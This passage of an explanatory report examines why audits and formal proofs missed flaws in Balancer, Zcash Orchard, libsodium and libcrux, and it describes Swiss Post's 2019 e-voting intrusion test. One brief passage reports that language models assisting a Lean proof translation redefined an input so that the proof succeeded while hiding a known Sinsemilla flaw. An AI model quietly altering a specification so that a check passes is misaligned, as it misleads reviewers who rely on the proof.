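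The defence also applies only until 11 August 2023. On that day, according to Immunefi's *Balancer Rounding Error Bugfix Review*, a researcher reported a critical rounding error in Balancer's Linear Pools. Immunefi, which runs bug bounties, puts the amount at risk at $242 million. Balancer paid the researcher $1 million, paused the pools it could and urged users of the others to withdraw, which cut the amount at risk to $40 million. BlockSec noticed attacks on the remaining funds from 27 August and counted more than $2.12 million stolen within a few weeks.

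From then on, Balancer and its auditors knew from experience that a one-unit error could empty a pool on the exchange. TOB-BALANCER-004 concerned the same type of pool and the same class of error, and its severity was still officially unknown. Trail of Bits' account doesn't mention anyone reviewing it again in the two years before the theft.

Another review came close to identifying the flaw in 2024, when Berachain, a blockchain project, hired the audit network Spearbit to examine Bex, its copy of Balancer v2. In *Bera Bex Security Review*, 0xIcingdeath, Xiaoming90 and colleagues (2024) reported four low-severity findings and none more serious. In the first, they listed eight past problems with Balancer, at least two of which involved rounding, and advised Berachain to document every known issue and how it had dealt with each one. Berachain acknowledged the risk, and about a year later Bex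 lost $12.4 million.

The report identifies the exact commit but doesn't list files, so a reader can't tell how far Berachain wanted Balancer's original arithmetic checked again. By default, the owners could pause a pool only during the first 90 days after launch, which 0xIcingdeath and colleagues considered too short for a system where finding bugs was slow and difficult.

### What the firms recommend

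OpenZeppelin blames the way clients buy audits. Four firms reviewed Balancer v2, each with its own scope, and Brener and colleagues argue that reviewers lose track of a codebase when they see it only in pieces. They want protocols to retain at least one security firm continuously, a service OpenZeppelin offers, so that someone follows every change and remembers why the developers made earlier decisions. In response to critics of auditing, OpenZeppelin cites the more than 700 serious flaws it has found before launch, but this doesn't show how many it missed.

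Under continuous review, a reviewer who remembered the comment from March 2021 might have objected when Balancer added the exchange rates in July. But Balancer was closer to having continuous review than OpenZeppelin's account suggests. It lists five reviews by Trail of Bits between April 2021 and October 2022, and Certora had worked with the project for about four years by the time of the theft. Trail of Bits knew about the rounding and came back to review the pools that were later drained, but the mathematics was out of scope for that review.

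Trail of Bits puts more weight on testing. It wants developers to write down which way every calculation must round and why, check those rules with fuzzers, and update the tests after each new kind of theft. Barda and colleagues, of the security company Check Point, likewise blame testing that checks whether single operations are correct but not what many of them do together. OpenZeppelin and Trail of Bits are both defending their own work, but their proposals are compatible.

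An easier measure would be to treat an undetermined finding as unfinished work and reopen it whenever a new contract starts relying on the same function or thieves use the same kind of error elsewhere. Under that rule, reviewers would have reopened the 2021 finding in September 2022 and August 2023.

Balancer v3 did not have the flaw. Its designers simplified the pools and specified a rounding direction for every calculation. Certora proved the rule about swapping back and forth, but only for a simplified pool, because the full vault was too complex for Certora's software. Trail of Bits' *Balancer v3* (2024) reports 21 findings from a six-week review. Three were high severity, and each described a way to drain the vault. The firm left the severity of two others undetermined.

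## Zcash Orchard: a flaw that two audits and four years of use did not reveal

The thefts from Euler and Balancer were visible on public ledgers, but a theft in Zcash could stay hidden because this digital currency lets users conceal who paid whom and how much. Orchard, then its newest private payment system, opened in May 2022 with a flaw that would have let a dishonest user spend the same money repeatedly. Two security firms had reviewed the upgrade that introduced Orchard. Four years later, a researcher found the flaw with the help of an AI model released the day before. There is no evidence that a thief found it first, but Zcash's privacy makes it impossible to prove cryptographically that none did.

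### How the network checks a payment it cannot see

Orchard is one of the shielded pools in which Zcash keeps hidden money. BlockSec's *Zcash Orchard Soundness Bug Analysis* (2026) describes how such a pool works. Each sum of money in the pool is a note, which can have any value, and the ledger stores only a scrambled version of it. To spend a note, the owner's wallet publishes a nullifier, a number calculated from the note and one of the owner's secret keys. Each note should have exactly one nullifier, so the network stops people from spending a note twice by rejecting any nullifier that has appeared before. The nullifier does not reveal which note was spent.

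The network's computers, called the verifiers, cannot access the note or the key, so they cannot calculate the nullifier themselves. The wallet, called the prover, therefore sends them a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing the secrets behind it. The statement is roughly "I own a real note, this is its nullifier, and the amounts balance."

A circuit defines what the prover has to show, as a list of equations about the cells of a table. The prover fills the cells with private values, and the proof shows that those values satisfy every equation. Soundness is the property that no false statement can pass. It depends on the list being complete, because the verifiers check only the equations in it and don't enforce a rule that the designers intended but left out.

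### The missing equation

One of Orchard's rules ties the owner's keys to the note. An address determines two points on an elliptic curve, whose points can be added by a fixed rule. Multiplying the first point, called the base, by one of the owner's keys must give the second. A spender who had to pass this check would need to use the right keys and would therefore publish the right nullifier.

To illustrate the flaw with ordinary numbers, suppose the base is 7, the result is 35, and the prover must show that they know the secret multiplier. Anyone can see that it is 5, but on an elliptic curve nobody knows a practical way to work it out. The circuit multiplies by repeated addition, with one addition per row, and each row has its own cell for the base.

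| | Honest prover | Dishonest prover |
|---|---|---|
| Secret number | 5 | 7 |
| Base written in every row | 7 | 5 |
| Do the rows add up to 35? | Yes | Yes |
| Is the base the same in every row? | Yes | Yes |
| Is it the base from the address, 7? | Yes | No, but no equation requires it |

The dishonest prover with the wrong secret number passes by using a wrong base that matches it. OSV's *GHSA-ww9q-8r59-xv46* (2026), an entry in a public database of software flaws, traces the real error to two lines in halo2_gadgets, a library of ready-made parts for circuits. The library multiplied in three stages and used faster formulas in the middle one. The two lines wrote the base into the middle stage's table with a function that fills a cell but adds no equation. Another equation kept the base the same from row to row, but no equation required it to match the base in the address.

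The library already had a function that fills a cell and requires it to equal an existing cell. The developers used it for the first row, and the equation between rows then ensured that the rest had the correct value.

Without the link, a dishonest prover could have passed the check with the wrong keys and published a new nullifier for a note that was already spent. According to OSV, someone who knew the private contents of another person's note could also have stolen it by authorising the spend without that person's spending key. Keeping the spending key on a separate hardware device would not have prevented this if the owner's wallet software had leaked the note's contents.

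The flaw resembles Euler's in that the existing code worked and a check was missing. Euler's missing check was a financial rule that any lender would recognise, while Orchard's was a rule that two cells in a table should hold the same number, which seems too obvious to need stating.

### Why honest use could not reveal it

An ordinary wallet copies the base from the address into every row, so the two values always agree. zkSecurity explains that a missing link of this kind is invisible while provers are honest. A test that creates a valid transaction and checks that the network accepts it will pass whether or not the equation exists.

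The same was true of every genuine payment that people made through Orchard in four years. Those payments were good evidence that Orchard accepted true statements, but even four years of them gave no reason to believe that it rejected false ones.

QuillAudits' *Zcash Orchard Bug and Formal Verification* (2026) points out that a fuzzer generating random valid transactions could run forever without finding the flaw. A tester who deliberately corrupted the prover's private values might miss it too. In the example above, changing the base in one row breaks the equation that keeps the rows equal. Changing it to 6 in every row keeps them equal, but five rows of 6 add up to 30 instead of 35. The circuit rejects both attempts and so appears sound. It accepts false values only when the secret number and the base are wrong in matching ways. Testers can write a dishonest prover that supplies such values,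 as zkSecurity did for two other parts of the library, but they must first suspect a particular link.

QuillAudits, which sells audits, argues that human readers are poorly suited to finding such flaws because they would have to trace every link between cells through the whole circuit at once. It also reports, without giving a source, that missing constraints and similar errors account for more than 80% of the findings in published audits of such circuits. If that figure is right, auditors often find these errors, which weakens the argument about human limits. A reviewer could also have worked through the circuit one cell at a time, checking which equation fixes the value of each cell the prover fills. OSV now recommends much the same check to other projects that use the library.

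### What the two firms agreed to read

Electric Coin Co., which was developing Zcash at the time, hired NCC Group and QEDIT to review NU5, the upgrade that introduced Orchard. The company told users in *NU5 security assessments complete* that "no serious or critical issues were found in either audit". That was true, but the two firms had agreed to different scopes.

NCC Group began with the written specification in March 2021 and moved on to the code in June, according to its *Public Report*. The list of covered code in *Zcash NU5 Cryptography Review* (Alimi, Kircanski and Pornin, 2021) includes Orchard's main library "with the exception of the 'circuit' part" and does not mention halo2_gadgets.

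An appendix to the same report makes this less certain. In it, the reviewers write that all of Orchard's main library was in scope, and they give a different commit from the one in their list. They single out the circuit code for a hash function called Poseidon, but the appendix contains no comments on the circuit that multiplies points. The reviewers also mention that the scope changed and that some code was unfinished when they started on it. NCC Group probably did not review the faulty equations, but the report is not clear enough to be sure.

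NCC Group did examine multiplication on the same elliptic curve, in the ordinary program that calculates the answer. The reviewers noticed that the program's running time could leak information about secret numbers, and rated the problem low severity. They rated their other two findings low and medium. To expose this flaw, they would have had to check that the circuit forces a stranger to multiply correctly, which is a different job from checking that a program multiplies correctly.

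QEDIT's failure to report the flaw is harder to explain by scope. QEDIT worked on its review intermittently from 21 April to 24 September 2021. Its overview lists the proof system, the elliptic curve arithmetic and "the actual circuit implementation" of Orchard's spending rules. The multiplication check was one of those rules, so anyone reviewing the full circuit had to either check for the missing link or assume it was there.

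The overview lists topics rather than files. OSV dates the flaw from Orchard's activation on 31 May 2022, eight months after QEDIT finished, so the faulty lines may or may not have been in the version QEDIT read. If they were, QEDIT missed the flaw, and it belongs in the audit-to-exploit gap as one that a friendly researcher found first. Users could not tell from Electric Coin Co.'s announcement that only one of the two firms had clearly agreed to review the circuit.

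A later review shows how an old flaw can survive new audits. Das and Richter, in *ZCG OrchardZSA Protocol Final Audit Report*, examined an extension of Orchard for the security firm Least Authority. Their scope was mostly the differences between the extension and the original code, including changes to the library of circuit parts. This is a sensible use of a client's money if the original code is sound, but it means that each such review relies on the first one.

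### Found the day after a model's release

Taylor Hornby had been a security engineer at Electric Coin Co. and was one of the people for whom NCC Group prepared its 2021 report. In April 2026 Shielded Labs, another organisation working on Zcash, hired him to look for flaws before attackers could find them. According to *The Orchard Counterfeiting Vulnerability* (Wilcox, McGee and Hornby, 2026), Hornby used Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.8, released on 28 May, in a "highly targeted" review of the Orchard circuit and found the flaw on 29 May.

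Cryptocurrency & Blockchain News' *How One Guy Used Claude Code to Discover a Billion-Dollar Bug* (2026) reports that Hornby had built a framework of AI agents for auditing Zcash and directed them to look for failures of soundness and privacy. At about 6 p.m. one agent flagged a way to spend notes twice. Hornby then worked with the model for roughly six hours, giving it a few hints, to build a demonstration on a private test network. A wallet's balance on that network grew to more than 10 million ZEC (Zcash's currency), almost half of the 21 million that can ever exist.

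The demonstration was as useful as the discovery because it showed what the Orchard flaw could do. Hornby had established this by midnight, whereas the severity of Balancer's rounding error remained undetermined for four years after it was reported, because working out what it could do was laborious.

There is some evidence that the new model deserves most of the credit for finding the flaw. Least Authority's *AI Assisted Security Auditing in the Zcash Ecosystem* describes a seven-week project that used two slightly older models, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT 5.4, to audit code including Orchard and halo2. The auditors spent about two weeks building their tools, two to three weeks collecting possible flaws, and three weeks checking them and writing up the results. They confirmed 47 issues in five codebases and sent their final reports on 29 May, the day Hornby found the flaw. Their summary does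 not describe the individual issues, but OSV credits the discovery to Hornby alone, and BlockSec reports that earlier audits of the circuit with older models had missed the flaw.

But the two searches differed in more than the model. Least Authority's agents started with broad searches of whole codebases, including the software that runs the network, whereas Hornby, who knew Zcash very well, targeted one circuit. Least Authority lists a narrower focus among the improvements it would make. QuillAudits reports that Opus 4.8 found the flaw when someone pointed it at the multiplication code, but missed it three times out of four in broader runs. QuillAudits gives no source or number of runs, so the figure deserves little weight.

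If each run had roughly a one-in-four chance of finding the flaw, at least one of ten independent runs would find it about 94% of the time. Runs of the same model probably share blind spots, so the real figure would be lower.

The clean audit reports of 2021 showed what good reviewers could find at the time. By 2026 the reports had lost some of their value as evidence, even though the code had not changed, because a skilled reviewer or attacker could now find more in an evening. Least Authority therefore recommends that owners repeat such audits after major upgrades and after the release of new AI models.

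### Repairing the flaw without revealing it

Hornby reported the flaw shortly before midnight to engineers at the Zcash Open Development Lab (ZODL), who confirmed it within hours. They could not simply publish a corrected circuit, because anyone who compared it with the old one would have seen the flaw while the network was still vulnerable.

*Orchard Vulnerability Successfully Remediated*, a post on the Zcash community forum, describes the response. Developers first gave miners and exchanges an update that made the network refuse every Orchard transaction, which stopped any attack but revealed little about the cause. The first attempt to activate it failed, and a second patch took effect late on 1 June, less than three days after Hornby's report. The corrected circuit followed on 3 June, and Orchard reopened after about 24 hours offline.

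The repair was quick for a currency that no single organisation controls, since miners, exchanges and wallet makers all had to adopt it. Some adopted it late. In replies to the post, users complained that their wallets could not send money and that block explorers showed different versions of the ledger as current.

### Whether anyone had used it

Zcash has one safeguard that does not depend on the circuit. Deposits into a shielded pool and withdrawals from it are public, so a mechanism called the turnstile can keep a running balance for each pool and block any withdrawal that would take it below zero. *Several Zcash Vulnerabilities Successfully Remediated* (2026), another forum post, compares turnstiles to blast doors because they prevent anyone from moving more money out of a pool than people had deposited, even if some of the money in it is counterfeit.

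ZODL's engineers found no sign of counterfeiting in the turnstile figures, and the post about the repair assured users that their funds "remained safe". The figures do not fully support that assurance. Suppose honest users have deposited 100 ZEC in a pool, and someone counterfeits 30 and withdraws them. The recorded balance falls to 70, which the turnstile allows. The honest users still hold notes for 100 ZEC but can withdraw only 70. They have lost 30, even though the total supply of ZEC is unchanged.

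The turnstile would reveal an attack only if people tried to withdraw more than the pool's recorded balance. BlockSec notes that an attacker could have withdrawn small amounts over a long period without exceeding it. OSV also considers searching for suspicious transaction patterns, such as notes that multiply and then merge, but judges the method inconclusive because ordinary private payments vary so much. The turnstile's accounting also had a bug, which a researcher had reported in April 2026 among several Zcash flaws, though the developers said it posed no independent threat to users' money.

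Wilcox and colleagues still think it unlikely that anyone exploited the flaw earlier, for three reasons. Many of the world's best cryptographers had missed it for years. Hornby was unusually skilled, was looking for exactly this kind of problem, and had new AI tools that they say only defensive researchers could use. The developers also closed the flaw within days of Hornby finding it.

The first reason is the strongest. Experts who were paid or eager to find flaws did not find this one, so few thieves are likely to have found it. But one thief would have been enough, and a successful thief would have kept quiet. The other two reasons concern the race in the spring of 2026 and provide little evidence about the four years before it. Wilcox and colleagues also work on the currency they are assessing, though they tell users not to rely on their assessment or anyone else's.

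Blockstream works on Bitcoin, a rival currency, and its paper *What the Zcash Orchard Bug Reveals About Verifiable Supply* is predictably less forgiving. Yet it reaches a similar conclusion, that the best evidence suggests nobody withdrew counterfeit money but does not prove it.

Investors' doubts after the disclosure cost ZEC holders money, even though no theft is known to have occurred. BlockSec reports that the currency lost more than 40% of its value, and Cryptocurrency & Blockchain News puts the fall at about 60%, or more than $4 billion.

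Shielded Labs proposed to move everyone's money from Orchard into a new pool through the turnstile, which would count every coin. Wilcox and colleagues said this would let anyone verify the supply and prove that Orchard contained no counterfeits. They were right about the supply, because the new pool could never receive more from Orchard than people had put into Orchard.

The second is more doubtful. If people tried to withdraw more than the recorded balance, that would be strong evidence of counterfeiting. But successful withdrawals would not rule it out, because some owners lose their keys and can never withdraw. In the example above, if honest users had lost the keys to 30 of their 100 ZEC, a counterfeiter could have withdrawn 30 and the honest users their remaining 70 without triggering the turnstile. One user who replied to the announcement raised another problem, that a counterfeiter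 who moved quickly could withdraw before the honest owners.

The new pool, Ironwood, was in use by November 2026. Smith (2026), in *Zcash Developers Urge $300M Move From Legacy Sapling Pool*, reports that developers were then asking users to move money into it from Sapling, an older pool that the Orchard flaw had not affected. The developers called the move a precaution against cryptographic risks, including future quantum computers. Ironwood protects the supply from now on, but opening it does not show what happened in Orchard between 2022 and 2026.

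### A proof of the repaired circuit

The developers also wanted better evidence that no similar flaw remained. Shielded Labs began a project to formally verify the Orchard circuit, and the Tachyon Foundation hired zkSecurity for its one-week review in June. zkSecurity's *Audit of Zcash* (2026) identifies the exact releases it examined, which were the repaired versions.

zkSecurity's two consultants spent much of the week on a proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a mathematical argument. They proved that the complete circuit for an Orchard transaction was sound, meaning that any values satisfying its equations also obey the rules in the specification. The proof has no gaps and takes only one fact for granted, the number of points on the elliptic curve.

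Attempting a proof of this kind could have exposed the original flaw. The claim that the old circuit multiplied the right base was false, so any attempt to prove it would have failed at the middle stage, where no equation linked the address to the base in the table.

The proof applies to the software only if both use the same circuit, and zkSecurity's AI-assisted hand translation cannot guarantee that. A translator who expects two values to match can easily write down the equation that the programmers forgot. The proof then succeeds even though the software is still broken.

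During the review, one part of the library, a hash function called Sinsemilla, proved unsound when given an empty message. This made the required proof impossible, so the language models helping with the translation defined the input so that it always contained at least one piece. The proof then succeeded but no longer showed the flaw, although no one had decided to leave it out. The flaw did no harm to Orchard, which never hashes an empty message, and zkSecurity reported it separately.

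People had not written or reviewed all of the detailed specifications either, though zkSecurity's staff reviewed and helped write the main one. The firm believes its process would have exposed any soundness gap in the complete circuit "with very high probability". That may be right, but the firm offers no measurement. Translators who had not heard of the flaw could provide some evidence by working from the old circuit, to show how often their versions kept the flaw.

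At the client's request, the review also left out parts of the library that Orchard does not use. zkSecurity warns that one of them, a circuit for the hash function SHA-256, is known to contain serious soundness problems. Another project could adopt the library because experts had proved Orchard correct, and then build on the unreviewed SHA-256 circuit.

zkSecurity is now working on a version of the proof that a computer checks against the equations the software really produces, with people reviewing the specification at every level. This would remove the risk of a faulty translation. The reviewers would still have to decide whether the specification says everything it should.

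## libsodium and libcrux: flaws in well-studied and formally verified code

Most programs that encrypt messages or check signatures rely on a ready-made library. libsodium, a popular free one, had an independent assessment in 2017 and went 13 years without a recorded vulnerability. The developers of libcrux, a younger library, formally verified much of its code. Both libraries still had flaws, some only a line or two long. Developers and researchers found and reported them, so these cases are evidence of what reviews and proofs miss rather than examples of theft.

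### A test of one coordinate instead of two

libsodium's maintainer set out to make cryptography simple, with high-level functions for people who do not want to know which algorithms they are using. Over the years, some programmers began using its low-level functions as parts for their own cryptography. The flaw was in one of these.

The function checks whether a point on an elliptic curve, typically one received from an untrusted source, belongs to the curve's main group, where all the cryptography is supposed to happen. Only an eighth of the curve's points do. The function multiplies the point by a fixed number. If the point is in the main group, the result is always (0, 1), the curve's equivalent of zero. Otherwise, the result is one of seven other points, including (0, −1).

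The maintainer explains in *A vulnerability in libsodium* that the code checked only whether the first coordinate was 0. It therefore accepted points that landed on (0, −1), about one in seven of those outside the main group. Testing could have found this flaw much more easily than Orchard's. Twenty random points from outside the group would have exposed it about 95% of the time, but someone had to think of testing invalid points.

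The maintainer found the flaw by accident in late 2025, while experimenting with a way to check many signatures at once. Libsodium's results disagreed with those of code first written in the programming language Zig. The Zig code had the second comparison. Comparing the results of two versions of the same function is an easy way to find errors, unless both contain the same one. The fix shipped by the Linux distributor SUSE is a few lines long and comes with a new test.

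Only programs that used this function to check points from untrusted sources were at risk, mostly those with custom cryptography. libsodium's ordinary signature functions never call it, and the keys they generate are always in the right group. NVD's *CVE-2025-69277* (2025), the US government's entry for the flaw, describes it as affecting "atypical use cases", and Ubuntu's *CVE-2025-69277* (2025) rates its severity as medium, at 4.5 out of 10.

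As with Orchard, years of trouble-free use were weak evidence about this function, and most of the library's many users never ran it.

### The assessment came before the function

Private Internet Access, a VPN company, paid for the 2017 assessment of libsodium. According to the company's *Libsodium Audit Results*, the cryptographer Matthew Green of Cryptography Engineering examined versions 1.0.12 and 1.0.13. Its full report, *Libsodium v1.0.12 and v1.0.13 Security Assessment*, came out that August. The report calls libsodium "a secure, high-quality library" and lists only minor problems.

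Green could not have found the faulty function in those versions. libsodium's changelog lists it as new in version 1.0.16, and file dates on Launchpad, a code-hosting site, put that version in December 2017. The case is therefore not an example of audited code that was later exploited.

The assessment may have contributed indirectly to the flaw. Green noted in a footnote that a neighbouring routine, which converts signing keys into encryption keys, did not check that its input was on the curve. Green thought this unlikely to matter for security, but the developers decided to add a check. The new check, in version 1.0.14, also tested whether the input was in the main group, which is the job of the internal helper that lacked the comparison. If the check already used that helper, a fix introduced the flaw, as happened with Euler.

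Green also tried to prove that some of libsodium's algorithms matched a formal specification, using tools from the company Galois. The tools were incompatible with the library, and the deadline passed. Private Internet Access updated the page in 2024, but it still describes this work as in progress.

### What Cryspen had proved

Cryspen, a company in Paris, develops libcrux and hpke-rs, a related library that encrypts messages to a recipient's public key. Its co-founder Karthikeyan Bhargavan explains what the proofs cover in *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (Bhargavan, 2026).

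For newer algorithms, Cryspen's developers write the code in Rust and use a set of tools called hax to verify it in F*, a language for machine-checked proofs. They aim to prove that the code never crashes and that its results match a mathematical specification. These algorithms include ML-KEM, for agreeing on a secret key, and ML-DSA, for digital signatures, which are both US standards designed to resist future quantum computers.

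Cryspen verified many of libcrux's core modules, but not all of its code. Users also have to trust the system libraries, the compiler, the proof tools and the hand-written code that connects the verified parts to the outside world.

Bhargavan's experience with an older library, HACL*, is the best evidence in his essay that the proofs are worth having. HACL* has about 135,000 lines of code generated from verified source and 1,800 lines of unverified C. In nine years, its developers twice found errors in the specifications. More often, users found bugs in the unverified C, which is just over 1% of the total. The imbalance is striking even though Bhargavan gives no exact count and reviewers who trust the proofs will naturally look for bugs elsewhere.

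Attempting a proof can also expose flaws in other people's code. In the 2025 conference slides *High Assurance Post Quantum Cryptography*, Bhargavan reports that Cryspen's verification work uncovered a timing leak that several other implementations of ML-KEM's predecessor shared.

### Wrong output and a repeating counter

In November 2025 the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda reported that libcrux produced different keys and signatures on two ARM computers from the same starting value. According to RustSec (2025), a database of flaws in Rust software, the cause was an unverified fallback used when a special processor operation was not available. The fallback passed the wrong arguments, corrupting a hash function and causing wrong shared secrets and invalid signatures. Bhargavan admits introducing the bug, in code that never ran on the newer ARM machines used for testing.

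Symbolic Software, Nadim Kobeissi's consultancy, then found five more flaws in Cryspen's libraries and reported them in *On the Promises of 'High-Assurance' Cryptography* (2026). The most serious concerned the message counter in hpke-rs. Each message in an encrypted session needs a different number, called a nonce, which hpke-rs calculated from that counter. If two messages share a nonce, an attacker may be able to read them or forge others.

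The counter could hold about 4.3 billion values, after which the finished program silently started again from zero. The developers had included a check for this, but its limit was far larger than any value the counter could hold, so it never triggered. A reviewer who saw the check without working out whether it could ever trigger would have been wrongly reassured.

RustSec's *Nonce Reuse in HPKE Context* (2026) rates the flaw critical, at 9.3 out of 10. Programs that started a new session for every message were safe. In a session sending 1,000 messages a second, the counter would have taken about 50 days to repeat. A repeat would have been as serious as the rating suggests, but few programs are likely to have sent enough messages in one session to come close.

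Another flaw, like libsodium's, was a missing comparison. The standard for this kind of encryption requires software to stop if the secret two parties calculate is all zeros, since anyone could guess it. RustSec's *Missing Check for All-Zero X25519 Shared Secret* (2026) confirms that hpke-rs skipped this check when it used one of its supporting libraries. Other flaws were milder, including one that reduced the number of possible signing keys from 2^256 to 2^251, which Symbolic Software accepts is still far too many for an attacker to search.

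### Whether the marketing promised too much

Kobeissi objects mainly to how Cryspen labelled libcrux. Cryspen advertised it as formally verified and as offering "the highest level of assurance", and Kobeissi argues that users take this to cover the whole library. On this view, a verified core inside carelessly written, unverified code gives people unwarranted confidence.

Bhargavan replies that formal verification removes whole classes of error from large parts of the code so that reviewers can concentrate on the rest, and that it was never supposed to mean the code has no bugs. He says Cryspen always explains this to its users, that libcrux is still in pre-release, and that anyone thinking of using it should talk to the developers first.

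Kobeissi has the better case on the label "formally verified". The sentence in the 2025 slides that applies it to libcrux's ML-KEM and ML-DSA has no qualification, although the slides list some leaks that the checks cannot prevent. Cryspen also began revising its documentation that week to describe the limits more precisely. But Kobeissi goes too far in suggesting that formal verification is not designed to catch the flaws described in the first post. A proof that key generation followed its standard would have caught the reduced number of keys, but Cryspen had not extended its proofs to that code.

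Both sides have interests at stake. Cryspen sells high-assurance software. Symbolic Software (2026) describes itself as a consultancy that offers security audits, and in May 2026 it released a competitor to hpke-rs. However, RustSec also lists the main flaws, so readers don't have to rely on Symbolic Software's word for them.

Kobeissi and Cryspen also argued over disclosure. Symbolic Software's *Cryspen's Approach to TLS* (2026) gives Kobeissi's version, in which Cryspen rejected Symbolic Software's proposed fixes, blocked its account, called its conduct irresponsible and then applied the fixes without credit. A critic quoted in Briefly's *Cryptographer fights RustSec ban over bug reports* thought Kobeissi had not acted in good faith or proportionately.

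Cryspen's first notice did not serve users well, whoever behaved worse in the dispute. In GitHub's *Bug fixes in hpke-rs, hpke-rs-rust-crypto* (2026), Cryspen described the counter repair as a fix for a "potential overflow in context counter". Few readers would have guessed from this that RustSec would call the same flaw critical. Bhargavan later told The Register that "we did not do great with these advisories", according to flyingpenguin's *RustSec Integrity Breach Hides Dangerous Crypto Flaw*, a blog post that sides with Kobeissi.

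### Unverified code around the proof

A formally verified library can contain code that no proof covers. *Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) reports thirteen flaws in Cryspen's libraries, nine of them in unverified code. One of the nine caused decryption failures in the messaging service Signal.

Unverified code can also undo the benefit of a proof. In one part of libcrux, the verified decryption function correctly returned an error when it received a damaged message, but the unverified code that called it then crashed the program. A developer had disabled a line in the same file that would have handled the error properly.

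Kobeissi found the same types of failure in verified code from Amazon's cloud business. The two companies differed in how well they documented what they had proved and whether they regularly reran the proofs.

### A wrong or incomplete specification

Bhargavan wrote in the February reply that nobody had yet found a bug in libcrux's verified code. Kobeissi's firm, Symbolic Software, answered with *We Found Bugs in CE Labs' Verified Code* (2026), which calls Cryspen "CE Labs". The paper reports two errors in the specification of ML-KEM and one in a proof.

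The first error was in rounding. To save space, ML-KEM compresses numbers between 0 and 3,328 into a few bits and later expands them again. Both steps involve a division, which is usually rounded to the nearest whole number by adding half the divisor before dividing. The specification added 1,664 in both steps, which is correct for compression, where the divisor is 3,329, but wrong for expansion, where the divisor is a power of two.

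| Bits | Compressed value | Expanded by the specification | Correct result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 832 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 2,496 | 1,665 |
| 10 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| 11 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

The specification's formula gives the right answer for 1,408 of the 2,048 possible values at 11 bits, so someone spot-checking it there could easily have passed it. Symbolic Software says the specification was wrong for every input at all five settings it lists, which is incorrect for the 11-bit setting.

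The program rounded correctly, so users got the right results. But because the specification was wrong, an attempt to complete the proof would have failed and exposed the error. No one noticed because Cryspen's build settings made F* accept that part of the proof without checking it. The false proof went unnoticed for a similar reason. It relied on a claim that numbers as large as 4,095 fit into a single bit, but the default settings skipped checking the slow modules, including this one.

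Symbolic Software found no automated job that ever turned those checks on, although Cryspen's documentation listed the module as fully verified. Bhargavan says that all the code in the repository must be reverified before any proposed change is merged. If Symbolic Software read the settings correctly, changes could be merged without reverifying these modules. Anyone relying on a machine-checked proof should therefore find out when the check was last run.

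If the code had contained the same rounding mistake as the specification, the proof would have succeeded and the software would have been wrong. A specification can also be correct but incomplete, like the rules about Balancer's shares that set no limit on the price of a trade. A proof that a function returns the right answer is still valid if the function's running time reveals the secret key.

### A model that differs from the code that runs

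To verify fast code in F*, people first have to describe what each special processor operation does. The proof depends on those descriptions being correct, because F* doesn't check them against a working processor. Symbolic Software's *Even More Bugs in Cryspen's libcrux* (2026) reports that one such description was wrong. It described a multiplication in AVX2, a set of operations on Intel-type processors that handle several numbers at once. Proofs that relied on the description were unsound, even if F* had checked every step. The hand translation behind the Lean proof for Zcash carries the same kind of risk.

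Compilers create another difference. Cryspen's developers write code whose running time should not depend on secret values, but Bhargavan warns that a compiler can rearrange the code so that its running time does. Cryspen offers no proof that the compiled program is free of these timing leaks.

Some libraries also contain several versions of the same algorithm. In May 2026, RustSec's *Signature Verification on AVX2 Platforms Mishandles Edge Case* (2026) disclosed that libcrux's AVX2 code for ML-DSA could accept a specially made invalid signature if the attacker had also created the verification key. RustSec rates the flaw as high severity (8.2) and says it affects only the AVX2 version. Even a flawless proof of the portable version would not have protected users whose computers ran the faster AVX2 code.

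## Swiss Post's voting system: a four-week intrusion test and the flaws it did not find

In early 2019 Switzerland's postal service invited people around the world to attack its new online voting system for four weeks. Nobody broke in or changed a vote. During those weeks, three researchers who had not signed up for the test read the system's source code. They found that insiders could change votes and still produce a mathematical proof that the count was correct. There is no evidence that anyone did this, and the new system had never been used in a real vote.

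### What the system had to guarantee

Swiss cantons have offered online voting in trials since 2004. From 2016, four of them used a system that Swiss Post ran and had developed with help from Scytl, a Barcelona company. It was certified for up to half of the voters, according to *How not to prove your election outcome* by Haines, Lewis and colleagues. To serve all voters, Swiss Post needed a new version that met a stricter standard.

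The old system had individual verifiability, meaning that voters could check that their own votes had arrived intact. Each voter received a sheet by post with a secret code for every possible answer. After someone voted, the servers worked out codes from the encrypted vote and displayed them on the voter's screen, and the voter compared them with those on the sheet. If malicious software on the voter's computer had changed a yes to a no, the codes should not have matched.

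The codes could not protect votes from the people who counted them. In the new version, several servers took turns shuffling and re-encrypting the votes, so that nobody could link a decrypted vote to a voter. Each server also removed part of the encryption. A dishonest server could replace votes while shuffling them, so each server had to supply two zero-knowledge proofs, which Zcash also uses for hidden payments. One had to show that the same votes came out as went in, and the other that the server had done its part of the decryption correctly.

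Cryptographers' usual standard is universal verifiability, which means that anyone can check such proofs and that the proofs are reliable even if every server is dishonest. Swiss law required slightly less. Auditors would check the proofs, which had to be reliable as long as at least one part of the server side was honest. Swiss Post compared this check to a recount of paper ballots. It was meant to let voters avoid having to trust whoever ran the servers, including Swiss Post.

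### Earlier reviews and the rules of the test

In 2017 Swiss Post announced that outside certification bodies had examined the old system's protocol, software, infrastructure and operations "in great detail". Motherboard reported in March 2019 that the accounting firm KPMG had also carried out three audits. Swiss Post had not published KPMG's reports, so outsiders could not tell what the audits were meant to cover. Scytl had written a formal security proof for the new version.

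The federal government and the cantons then added a public intrusion test, a penetration test open to anyone. The Swiss Federal Chancellery's factsheet, *Öffentlicher Intrusionstest* (2019), sets out the rules. The test would last four weeks, the same length of time that the electronic ballot box is online in a real vote. Participants could try to change votes, read them or bypass the system's protections, and Swiss Post's consent shielded them from prosecution.

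The organisers excluded four kinds of attack and gave a reason for each:

- **The cantons' own computers.** The cantons decrypt and count the votes on machines with no network connection, so a remote test would reveal little about them.
- **Flooding the servers with traffic.** This would have stopped everyone else from testing.
- **Voters' computers.** Attacking other people's machines is illegal, and the organisers could not have told a simulated attack from a real one.
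- **Deceiving staff or voters.** They knew about the test and would have been unusually careful.

These reasons are sensible, but the exclusions left only one type of attacker, an outsider trying to get into Swiss Post's voting servers over the internet. The factsheet acknowledges that such a test cannot prove online voting is secure.

Swiss Post offered between 100 and 50,000 Swiss francs per report, up to a total of 150,000. Motherboard reported that changing votes in the mock election would earn 20,000 francs, and that changing them undetected would earn at least 30,000.

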